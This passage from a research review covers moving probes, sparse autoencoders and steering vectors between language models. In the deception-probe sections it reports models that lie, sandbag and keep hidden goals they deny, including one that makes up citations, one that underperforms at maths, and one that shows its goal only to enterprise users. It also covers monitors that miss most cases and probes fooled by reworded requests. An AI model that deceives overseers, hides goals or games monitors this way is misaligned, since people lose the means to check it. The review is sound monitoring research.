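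The better reason to reuse an SAE unchanged is that its latents keep their exact definitions. A researcher who wants to know how fine-tuning changed a model needs a fixed measure, and adapting the SAE would partly hide the change. Someone who relies on only two or three latents can skip most of the general tests and treat each latent as a probe, running it on labelled examples in both checkpoints and comparing the AUROC and the share of examples above the threshold.

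If reconstruction has become much worse, it makes sense to adapt the SAE next. Google DeepMind did this for the chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues justify the choice partly by citing the 2024 base-to-chat tests as evidence that latents stay interpretable, but Kissane and colleagues, who ran those tests, explicitly said they had not evaluated this. The Pythia results are a reason to check interpretability after adaptation, at least for the latents a project depends on. One way is to collect the texts that most activate a latent before and after adaptation, and see whether the old description still picks out the new texts.

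Retraining makes sense when the new model is too different from the old one, as with Gemma v1 2B, or when the old SAE was too small or trained on the wrong kind of text. Apart from cost, the main drawback is that the new latents won't line up with the old ones, so a concept that seems to have disappeared may still be in the model and missing only from the new SAE.

Other methods fall between these choices. A crosscoder can learn one dictionary for both a base model and its successor. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) uses crosscoders to track which concepts change or appear during chat training. They suit research on the change itself, but every new pair of models needs a new crosscoder. For a larger model, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo et al., 2025) converts a smaller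 model's SAE with a linear map and starts training from the result, which can halve the compute needed for training.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) instead keeps a single SAE and trains a pair of adapters for each model, which translate its activations into a shared space and back. One SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on activations from four models, kept 93.8% to 98.8% of the usefulness of SAEs trained separately for each model. It also worked on a fifth model, OLMo, without retraining. If this holds up, a publisher could describe each latent once for many models. But the percentages, like the loss recovered, are based on a lenient comparison with zeroed activations, and the paper's example latents are ones for which agreement across models was unusually high.

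## Experiments: steering vectors on later checkpoints and on other models

To be useful on a new model, a steering vector has to change the model's behavior by about the intended amount without damaging its other abilities. Few experiments have tested this on later checkpoints of the same model. There is more evidence on moving vectors between different models, which requires learning a map from one model's activations to the other's.

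### Why steering is harder than detection

Bajwa and Poesio found that a direction that detects a concept well may steer badly. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this more widely, in chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They built a series of directions, ranging from the plain difference of means to one adjusted for the spread of activations within each class. Stronger steering disturbs a model more, so they compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

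Users also have to choose how strongly to apply a steering vector, and the right strength can differ greatly between models. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the average variance of a coordinate within a class was about 0.01 in the Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in the Gemma model, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.1 and 63 to 84. Adding 1 to a coordinate is therefore a very large change in Llama and a negligible one in Gemma. A publisher can help by stating the strength relative to the size of the activations, but users still have to tune it. This takes more work than tuning a probe's threshold, because users have to generate replies at several strengths and judge them all instead of just scoring some texts.

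### When fine-tuning follows steering

Steering normally doesn't change a model's weights, but a developer can build some kinds of steering into the weights, so that everyone who downloads the model gets the steered behaviour. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effect lasts when someone fine-tunes the model afterwards.

One of their two target behaviours was brevity. They found a direction for it by comparing prompts that ask for brief and long answers, and edited the weights of five chat models to write more strongly along it. They then fine-tuned all the weights in two ways. One was supervised training on a general instruction dataset. The other was RLHF, reinforcement learning in which a model of human preferences scores the replies. To measure brevity, they counted the tokens in replies to 300 prompts that asked for a short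 summary. The share of the effect that survived is

preservation = (original length − length after fine-tuning) / (original length − steered length)

For Qwen3-14B after supervised training, this is (30.8 − 26.8) / (30.8 − 17.1), or 0.29.

| Model | Original length | Steered | Then supervised training | Preservation, supervised | Then RLHF | Preservation, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
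| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |

Preservation after supervised training averages 0.73, but no model is close to that. The Llama models kept the whole effect, and the other two lost most or all of it. Supervised training may itself shorten replies, which would explain the values above 1. Glass and colleagues checked for this only with RLHF, where unsteered models averaged 95.9 tokens and steered ones 59.4.

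The other edit made models refuse less often. It lost 69% of its effect after supervised training but only 2% after RLHF. About 0.1% of the supervised examples were refusals, which was apparently enough to bring refusal back. Glass and colleagues conclude that a steered behaviour fades when the training data counteracts it. That is plausible, but they did not vary the amount of opposing data, and their conclusion doesn't explain why SOLAR's replies became long again. The two training methods also used different datasets, so the results don't show that RLHF itself preserves more of an edit's effect.

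Across all 20 runs, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, even when the original behaviour came back. The model must have learned another way to produce that behaviour, so checking that the edit is still in the weights is not enough to show that the steering still works.

Glass and colleagues did not steer again after fine-tuning, so these results don't show what happens when a user adds an old vector to a fine-tuned model. They suspect that the old direction would no longer control a behaviour that had returned by another route. They advise steering while the model runs, where possible, and recomputing the vector after fine-tuning.

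### A checkpoint trained with the vector

Developers can also add a vector during fine-tuning and leave it out afterwards. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, using a vector that points from a model's average activation on its own answers to its average activation on the reference answers. Tested without the vector, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 62.9% on school maths problems after this training, compared with 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

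The resulting checkpoint did worse with the vector added during the test than without it, even though it had been trained with the vector present. Chen, Vyas and colleagues think the vector supplied the style of the reference answers during training, so the weights mostly learned what makes an answer correct. In support of this, they found that training had moved the activations in a direction almost at right angles to the vector. They propose a further test but have not yet run it.

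This vector was poor for ordinary steering: adding it to the checkpoint fine-tuned without it cut accuracy from 59.1% to 44.4%. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well other vectors work after further training. But a publisher who releases such a vector with its checkpoint should state that it was for training only, because users might otherwise assume they should apply it when running the model.

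### How to map a vector into another model

Separately trained models share no coordinates and often differ in width, so researchers usually learn a map between them before moving a vector:

1. Choose a layer in each model, often at a similar relative depth, and a set of neutral texts.
2. Run both models on every text and record the activations at matching tokens.
3. Find the matrix W and offset b that best fit A_R ≈ W·A_S + b, where A_S is the activation in the source model and A_R is the activation in the receiver.
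4. Multiply the steering vector v by W, and find a suitable strength by testing the result on the receiver.

The offset b is not needed in the last step because v is a difference between two averages. The mapping adds b to both averages, so the subtraction cancels it.

Suppose both models have two-number activations, and three neutral texts give:

| Text | Source | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (5, 1) |
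| 2 | (1, 0) | (5, 3) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (4, 1) |

The first text gives b = (5, 1). From the first text to the second, the source moves by (1, 0) and the receiver by (0, 2). From the first to the third, the source moves by (0, 1) and the receiver by (−1, 0). So W maps any (x, y) to (−y, 2x).

Suppose the source model's activations average (3, 1) for brief replies and (1, 0) for long ones. The brevity vector v is their difference, (2, 1), and Wv is (−1, 4). Applying the full map to the two averages gives (4, 7) and (5, 3), which also differ by (−1, 4). Using (2, 1) unchanged in the receiver would steer it 77° away from the right direction.

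A probe with the same numbers needs the other conversion described earlier. Its weights must become (−1, 1) and its offset must rise by 4 so that the receiver's activations get the same scores as the source's. Mapping a probe therefore requires b, although mapping a steering vector does not.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless includes the offset when mapping a vector. In the example, this would give (4, 5), which is 53° off. The size of the error in practice depends on how large b is compared with Wv, and their steering still worked. They fitted maps from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the 9-billion one on ten million tokens, and steered towards harmless targets such as writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and replying in French. With a mapped dog vector, the larger model continued an unrelated passage with a story about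 a dog-catcher.

Bello and colleagues report, however, that *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer et al., 2025) had mixed or negative results with linear maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear map. The paper also fitted its maps on the data used to make the steering vectors, so it did not test maps fitted on neutral text.

Sadeghi and Becker compared how well probes and steering vectors still work when mapped from one of their three models to another. Mapped probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. If that probe scored 0.90, the mapped one would score between 0.82 and 0.86. The mapped difference-of-means vector kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

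### Maps built from word vectors

Researchers can fit a map without running either model. To choose the next token, a language model compares its final activation with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Two models with the same vocabulary therefore have a matching pair of vectors for each token.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a matrix to 100,000 of these pairs and used it to map steering vectors from middle layers. This can work because each layer adds to the residual stream, so part of a vector added in a middle layer persists to the output. They moved vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to the 8-billion one. They also moved toxicity-reducing vectors between GPT-2 models of different sizes and tested them on 1,199 prompts. In most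 cases, the mapped vector had a similar effect to the receiving model's own vector.

The method depends on both models having token vectors arranged in a similar pattern. This mostly holds for the Llama 3 and GPT-2 models but not for the Gemma 2 models, which Lee, Weber and colleagues did not try to steer this way. Bello and colleagues steered Gemma 2 with maps fitted to activations, so a mismatch between token vectors doesn't rule out every linear map.

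In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) extended the idea to models from different families. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. They fitted maps between the models' directions on 6,000 words and steered with 300 others. A pure rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map, although the theory also allows for stretching and shearing. In another test, they rotated the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions from a text-only Llama model into a Qwen model that accepts images. The Qwen model then called the dog in a photo an elephant.

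If most models differ mainly by a rotation, converting artifacts would be simpler, because probes and steering vectors would need the same correction. But the 92% is measured against another mapped vector, not the receiver's own vector. Single words are also an easy case, because every model has a token for "elephant" but not for a habit such as answering briefly.

### Model stitching

Another way to test a map is model stitching, which means running one model up to a middle layer, converting its activations and letting a second model finish the computation. Chen, Merullo and colleagues, whose method for converting SAEs came up earlier, trained maps in both directions at once. They penalised the maps if converting an activation to the other model and back did not return the original.

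Stitching from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08, almost the same as the small model's own 3.07. In Gemma 2, stitching from the 2-billion-parameter model to the 9-billion one gave a loss of 3.28, well above the models' own losses of 2.52 and 2.36. Yet mapping the smaller model's activations to the larger model and back raised the smaller model's loss only to 2.53. A low loss after this round trip is therefore weak evidence that the receiving model can use the mapped activations.

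The two maps also convert an entire SAE. The new SAE maps the larger model's activation down, applies the old SAE and maps the result back up. Using the earlier symbols, with arrows for the direction of each map, its parts are

E′ = E·W↓,  c′ = E·b↓ + c,  D′ = W↑·D,  d′ = W↑·d + b↑

Without more training, the converted SAE performed poorly, leaving up to 42% of the variance unexplained in the larger Gemma model. One reason is that the smaller model's activations have 2,304 dimensions and the larger one's have 3,584, so the converted SAE can't detect or write anything in the remaining 1,280. Converted SAEs were more useful as a starting point for training. On a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, starting from one saved 30% to 50% of the compute needed to reach about 90% explained variance. That figure accounts for the compute used to fit the maps, but not to record activations. For small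 dictionaries, fitting the maps took more compute than it saved.

Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model was about as accurate on the 160-million-parameter model as a probe trained on the larger model itself.

Steering was less consistent. Chen, Merullo and colleagues made vectors that switch a Gemma model's replies from English to another European language, and tested them on 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language. The mapped vectors worked on average, but their effect ranged from almost nothing for some languages to nearly as much as the receiver's own vectors for others. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results. A publisher who finds that a map works for one vector can't assume it will work for the rest.

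### PRISM: precision, language and size

The most direct safety test concerns tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to take actions such as searching records. A model can refuse a harmful request in words and still propose the call that carries it out. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) looked for directions linked to such calls and tested whether steering against those directions made the calls rarer. Their 40 test scenarios, each in five languages, included a request to exclude job applicants from poor neighbourhoods.

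**Precision.** Developers often compress a model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. In two of the three model families, the compressed copy made more harmful calls, which gave the researchers more examples to learn from. They made a vector for the original model by combining its activations with the compressed copy's behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with this vector reduced harmful calls by 25.1 percentage points, compared with 26.5 for a vector based on the original's own behaviour. This shows that labels transfer between precisions, but not whether a vector made on a 16-bit model works on a 4-bit copy, which many people who download a vector will want to know.

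**Language.** Vectors made from examples in one language also worked in others, but often less well. In Llama, they reduced harmful calls by 44 points on average in their own language and by 20 points in the other four. Transfer was strongest between Spanish and Portuguese. In Hindi, vectors from other languages reduced harmful calls by only 5 points, compared with 40 for the Hindi vector. A vector made from all five languages reduced harmful calls in Arabic by 26 points, but there were only 11 Arabic scenarios and the uncertainty interval included zero.

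To move vectors to larger models, Bonás and colleagues fitted each map on 1,024 harmless inputs. Each model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so a full matrix between two models would have millions of entries, too many to determine from so few texts. The researchers therefore reduced each model's activations to their 256 main directions of variation, which left 65,536 coefficients to fit. Steering with the mapped vectors reduced harmful calls from 48% to 13% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 19% to 11% in Ministral-3-14B. Qwen3.5-27B made too few harmful calls for a reduction to be measurable. Reversing the mapped vectors increased harmful calls in all three larger models. Accuracy on legitimate tool tasks changed by −2.8 to +1.2 points across all the main interventions.

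A map's accuracy poorly predicted its effect on behaviour. The Ministral map predicted activations best and the Llama map worst, yet steering changed Llama's behaviour much more than Ministral's. This may be partly because the limits on how much ability a model could lose allowed only weaker steering in Ministral.

The sign of these effects is more certain than their size. Language models judged which calls were harmful, and the estimated reduction in Llama-3.1-70B ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge. Random directions had little effect on the larger models. But in one test with the vector reversed, a direction made from shuffled labels increased harmful calls in Llama-3.1-70B by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 for the mapped vector. So some of the effect may come from steering along any direction in which the prompts differ a lot, even one unrelated to harm.

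### Recompute the vector or learn a map?

Recomputing a single vector usually takes less compute than fitting a map, if the labelled examples are available. Each reply-language vector needed 100 pairs of sentences, so the receiver has to process 200 short texts. A PRISM map needed 1,536 inputs, including those used to choose its settings, and both models had to process them. The receiver therefore processes about as many inputs for one map as for recomputing eight vectors. The word-vector method takes much less compute, but only works if the models share a vocabulary and arrange it similarly.

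Both options still require tuning the steering strength on the receiving model, which can easily take more compute than either option itself. Bonás and colleagues generated 6,398 responses from each larger model to choose strengths. Someone who can't run the receiving model therefore can't use a map to steer it.

A map saves money when a user wants to move many vectors or a large SAE. It also helps when the labelled examples are too private or dangerous to share, or when the new model rarely shows the behaviour and so provides few examples. For a successor of the original model, recomputing is the better default. The user can first try the old vector unchanged, since the coordinates are probably similar, and then compare it with the recomputed one.

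| What the publisher supplies | To recompute the vector | To learn a map |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | the contrasting examples and their labels | neutral texts, or an exact list of items from a public dataset |
| Original model | name and checkpoint, for comparison | access to the weights, because users must run it |
| Vector | optional, as a check | required |
| Method | prompt format, layer, token positions and averaging rule | the same, plus the fitting method and its settings |
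| Tests | prompts and scoring rules for the behaviour and for other abilities, with results at several strengths | the same |

A publisher who has already fitted a map for a popular receiver can also release W and b, so users would no longer need to run the original model. For the two Gemma 2 models, W has 8.3 million entries, or about 33 megabytes at four bytes each.

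## Tests on new tasks and datasets

Even if the model never changes, a probe or steering vector can fail on texts unlike the ones its maker used. Many probes classify held-out examples from their own dataset almost perfectly but do much worse on another dataset about the same behaviour. Steering vectors can also change behaviours that nobody meant to affect.

### How a probe learns the wrong feature

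Training a probe finds whatever best separates the two sets of examples, which may not be the property its maker intended. Suppose each activation vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The second is 3 for commands and 0 for questions. If all the harmful training examples are commands and all the harmless ones are questions, the difference of means is (1, 3). With b = −5, harmful commands score 5 and harmless questions score −5, so the probe looks perfect on held-out examples from the same dataset.

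On a new dataset, harmful questions (1, 0) score −4 and harmless commands (0, 3) score 4. The probe gets every example wrong, and its AUROC is 0. Topic, length, or the model that wrote the text can mislead a probe in the same way.

Testing a probe only on new topics may not reveal that it has learned something other than honesty. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's honest and false answers about geography, and the probe perfectly separated honest from false answers about science and history. But the lies followed the same template in all three subjects, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

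### Apollo's deception probes and later tests

Much of the later work builds on deception probes that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, described in 2025. Its researchers trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using pairs of examples in which the assistant begins the same factual statement. The system prompt tells the model to be honest in one and deceptive in the other. The probe reads only the statement, which is the same in both, so any difference must come from how the model processed the instruction.

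They then tested the probes on less similar cases, including concealed insider trading and role-played characters with a reason to lie. Bajwa and Poesio report that Apollo's logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on the role-playing set. They reused the design on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained similar probes for high-stakes situations and sycophancy. For each behaviour, the table shows the probe that did best overall on new data. "Caught" is the share of positive examples that score above a threshold that flags 1% of the negative ones.

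| Behaviour | AUROC, held-out examples | Caught | New dataset | AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | too few examples | AI Liar | 0.974 | too few examples |
| Deception | 1.000 | too few examples | Roleplaying | 0.706 | 7.8% |
| High stakes | 0.993 | 86.2% | Anthropic-HH | 0.774 | 5.1% |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 86.2% | Maths | 0.879 | 20.0% |

The probe transferred well to one deception test, AI Liar, and poorly to the other, Roleplaying. AI Liar is built like the training data, in which the honest and deceptive versions contain the same answer and only the system prompt differs. In Roleplaying, the honest and deceptive versions contain different answers.

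Model size is probably only part of the reason Bajwa and Poesio's results are worse than Apollo's, although they suggest their smaller model as the explanation. An earlier study of high-stakes probes, which they cite, found an AUROC of 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and only slightly more, 0.916, on a 70-billion one. The gap on Anthropic-HH is much larger, with that study's attention probe scoring about 0.96 on the larger model and Bajwa and Poesio's scoring 0.755.

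The detection rates are more worrying than the AUROCs. A monitor that catches 5% of high-stakes conversations is close to useless, even if its AUROC of 0.774 sounds usable. A probe with an excellent AUROC can still have a low detection rate, because a strict threshold depends on the few harmless texts with the highest scores. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%.

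A probe can also miss information that is present in the activations. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Apollo's role-playing examples, again with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two other Apollo datasets on insider trading, and 0.606 on a third on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Probes trained on those three datasets themselves scored between 0.869 and 0.950, although they used only the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most.

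Yoo and Skapars then looked for a subset of these directions that would transfer better. At each step, they added the direction that most improved the result on the new dataset, but they always fitted the probe's weights to the role-playing examples. With 8 to 15 directions, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. The directions that the original probe relied on most did not transfer well.

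This search needs labels from the new dataset, which a publisher often won't have. As an alternative, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the role-playing examples at either end of each direction and judge whether the contrast between them would apply elsewhere. Using the 19 directions it rated highest raised the two scores to 0.881 and 0.662. The method is promising for the insider-trading set, but the sandbagging probe was still poor.

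### Text-only classifiers and rewritten prompts

Text-only classifiers, like the ones Tsatsos compared with his probes, can reveal shortcuts in other tests too. In *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the difference of means detected concepts in text with an average AUROC of 0.942. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, even though the test included passages that used related words in a different sense.

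In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argued more broadly against using probes to detect harmful requests. They trained probes on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using one collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary instructions for each probe. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but between 0% and 43% accurate on harmful prompts from two other collections. Classifiers based on short word sequences were also mostly more than 95% accurate on the original collections.

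Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. After GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probes flagged only 0% to 17%. The probes had evidently relied heavily on how requests are phrased in harmful-prompt datasets. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest prompts, which contain alarming words.

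When asked directly, three of the models correctly classified prompts as safe or unsafe at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset tested.

Wang and colleagues' experiments are too limited to support their conclusion that this weakness is inherent to probing. They trained each probe on only one collection of harmful prompts, and the harmless examples included no difficult cases. They also measured accuracy at a fixed threshold. The probes classified most ordinary prompts from a new collection correctly, so they may have ranked the new harmful prompts fairly well but scored them all too low for that threshold, as Tsatsos's probes did when he moved them from XSTest to OR-Bench. The experiments do show that a probe trained this way is unsafe to publish as a general detector of harmful requests.

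### Leaving out a whole dataset

A probe trained on many combined datasets can still learn to recognise the datasets rather than harmful text if each one contains mostly harmful or mostly harmless examples. If the developer splits the combined examples at random, every dataset appears in both the training and test sets, so this shortcut also works on the test set.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes it. The developer trains on all but one dataset, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) did this with 168,440 examples from 29 datasets, again using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The malicious examples included jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model processes. Only 7 of the 29 datasets contained both malicious and harmless examples.

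A linear probe on the last token of the user's message had an AUROC of 0.998 with a random split and caught 97.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. Its average AUROC was 0.814 on the seven mixed datasets when they were left out of training. It caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts in those datasets, even with a new threshold set for each one to keep false positives at 1%.

David and colleagues also tested four other probe designs, and the best had an average AUROC of 0.918. But the results depended more on which dataset they left out than on the design. At the usual threshold, all five designs flagged more than 97% of the conversations in one harmless dataset about tool use. An average over datasets would hide a failure like this, so publishers should report the result for each dataset.

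### Ordinary typos

David and colleagues also tested small edits that don't change what the user wants, such as hitting a neighbouring key or replacing a question mark with a full stop. With about three edits per message, the share of malicious prompts that the last-token probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

A typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43° to 56° on average. The effect on later tokens faded to less than 15% of its original size after about ten tokens. A probe that uses only the last token is therefore vulnerable to typos near the end of a message. Probes that use the whole message lost at most 0.5 percentage points. A larger probe that used only the last token did no better than the linear one.

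When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, a probe that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8 points, while probes that gave more weight to the most informative tokens lost about 4.

The best remedy for last-token probes was to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and read the activation at the end of that text. A probe retrained for this position caught 99.3% of malicious prompts without typos and 98.7% of those with a few. The model's reply doesn't change, because the software discards the added text before the model answers. Training on messages with typos helped less, raising detection on misspelled prompts to 93.8%. If a published probe uses an added text, its manifest needs to include the exact text.

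### Long prompts

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini show how much probe design and training data can help. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on cyberattack requests inserted into very long passages of code.

Averaging the probe's scores over tokens fails here because the many ordinary tokens outweigh the few harmful ones. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each. The average is about −1, so the probe misses the request. Taking the highest score finds it, but with so many tokens, a single ordinary one with an unusually high score can cause a false alarm.

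| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learned token weights) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, highest-scoring 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 sets of weights | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

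Training on long prompts worked, but used 22 times as many resources as training on short ones. Scoring the prompt in windows of ten tokens worked nearly as well without that increase.

No probe design handled every kind of new data. The window probe, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments, missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Passing the 8% of requests with the most uncertain scores to a language model reduced the overall error below that of the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty intervals are wide.

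### More varied examples of lying

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the most ambitious attempt to train a general deception probe. The dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, which differ in topic and format. Most begin with an existing example of an honest or deceptive answer and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The reply can be yes or no, and "yes" is true after an honest answer but false after a deceptive one, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the word.

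The dataset contains equal numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts, and the researchers controlled for length and number of messages. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Two weaknesses are that most of the situations are artificial and only 5.5% of the transcripts include a model's reasoning.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on samples of 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts and tested them on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. Performance improved with sample size, up to the full dataset. Every sample included all 28 families in equal numbers, so this shows the benefit of more examples but doesn't measure the benefit of more variety.

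Larger probes clearly helped on Kimi K3, one of the biggest models. Linear probes had an AUROC of 0.89 there, small neural networks had 0.94, and two designs that read more tokens had 0.98. On most of the other models, the AUROCs of the four designs were within 0.05 of each other.

They also tested whether the probes could detect lies that can't be identified from the transcript. They used eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. One, for example, makes up citations when asked about AI safety. The probes had to separate a model's false denials of its own goal from its true denials of goals it didn't have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at maths. An earlier study had found probes ineffective on seven of these models.

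But a simpler method did just as well as the main probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the main probe. The researchers also kept only the false denials that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged and the true denials that it had not, which may have removed some of the harder cases.

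One model pursued its goal of steering users towards a fictional cloud provider only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. In those conversations, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials of this goal, with 2% false positives. When the prompt described a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. An auditor who tests only one setting could therefore miss the goal.

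### Sharing the examples or the probe

Hollinsworth and colleagues say they have released both the dataset and their trained probes. The dataset is useful to more people than the probes, whose weights fit only the activation space of the model they were trained on. Most of the dataset's labels don't depend on the model. For example, if a transcript shows that a software test failed and the assistant then says it passed, that statement is false whichever model reads the transcript. The researchers could therefore use the same labels to train probes for nine models, and again for each of the eight models with hidden goals.

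This advantage disappears when the label depends on what a particular model believes. For example, "I have no hidden goal" is a lie from one model and true from another. In another experiment, the researchers asked models multiple-choice questions, kept the questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, and then pressured it to change its answer. Anyone testing a new model would have to repeat that procedure.

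Publishing the examples also lets others look for shortcuts and fix them. They can train a text-only classifier, leave out one dataset at a time, or add examples from their own traffic. Yoo and Skapars's choice of directions and David and colleagues' remedies for typos all involve retraining the probe, which isn't possible with only w and b. Publishers should record which dataset each example came from and keep matched pairs together to make these checks and fixes easier.

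Sharing the probe makes more sense than sharing the examples if they contain private conversations or detailed attack instructions. It also saves work for people who use exactly the same checkpoint, and lets them reproduce the published scores. Where both can be released, users can compare a retrained probe with the original. If the two score very differently on the same examples, something in the set-up has probably changed.

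Researchers can also run probes on an open model while it processes transcripts from a closed one. *AgentDecept* fed transcripts of Gemini agents to the open model GLM-4.7-Flash and ran its probes on GLM's activations. Outsiders could use a published probe this way without access to Gemini's weights, but it would detect only what GLM can infer from the text, not what Gemini computed when writing it.

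### Steering compared with prompting

A prompt can often change a model's behaviour, so a steering vector should be better than a prompt in some way. Wu and colleagues compared the two on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 chat models. They made most of the steering vectors from 144 examples per concept. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

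| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent, chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The score for prompting rose from about 0.7 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter model, while the scores for steering with a difference of means barely changed. Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples made them much better at detection but no better at steering.

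These results are a good reason to include a prompting baseline with any published steering vector. They are less informative about safety, because getting a model to mention a bridge is different from getting it to be honest under pressure. The benchmark also didn't test jailbreaks, which can override a prompt.

Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes vector worked much better on prompts like those used to make it than on new data. A language model rated the urgency of the replies from 1 to 10. On the familiar kind of prompt, the strongest setting raised the average rating from 4.1 to 7.5. On real conversations from another dataset, it raised the average only from 1.7 to 2.4 and made the replies less coherent.

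Their sycophancy vector did carry over to maths questions, but the questions followed the same template as the training examples. At a moderate strength, the average sycophancy rating rose from about 1 to 9.4, while coherence fell to 4.2. Doubling the strength reduced coherence to 1, the lowest possible rating. Each average comes from only 24 replies.

### Side effects of steering

Even when a vector works, it may change other behaviours. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to answer harmful requests, to make fewer false statements or to show less bias, then measured the effects on 17 datasets. They summarised the side effects as

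entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

where the average covers the datasets that were not the target. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out. If one score rises by 5 points and another falls by 5, the entanglement is 5. The measure therefore treats an improvement as a side effect too, and a user needs the separate scores to tell whether a vector made the model safer or less safe.

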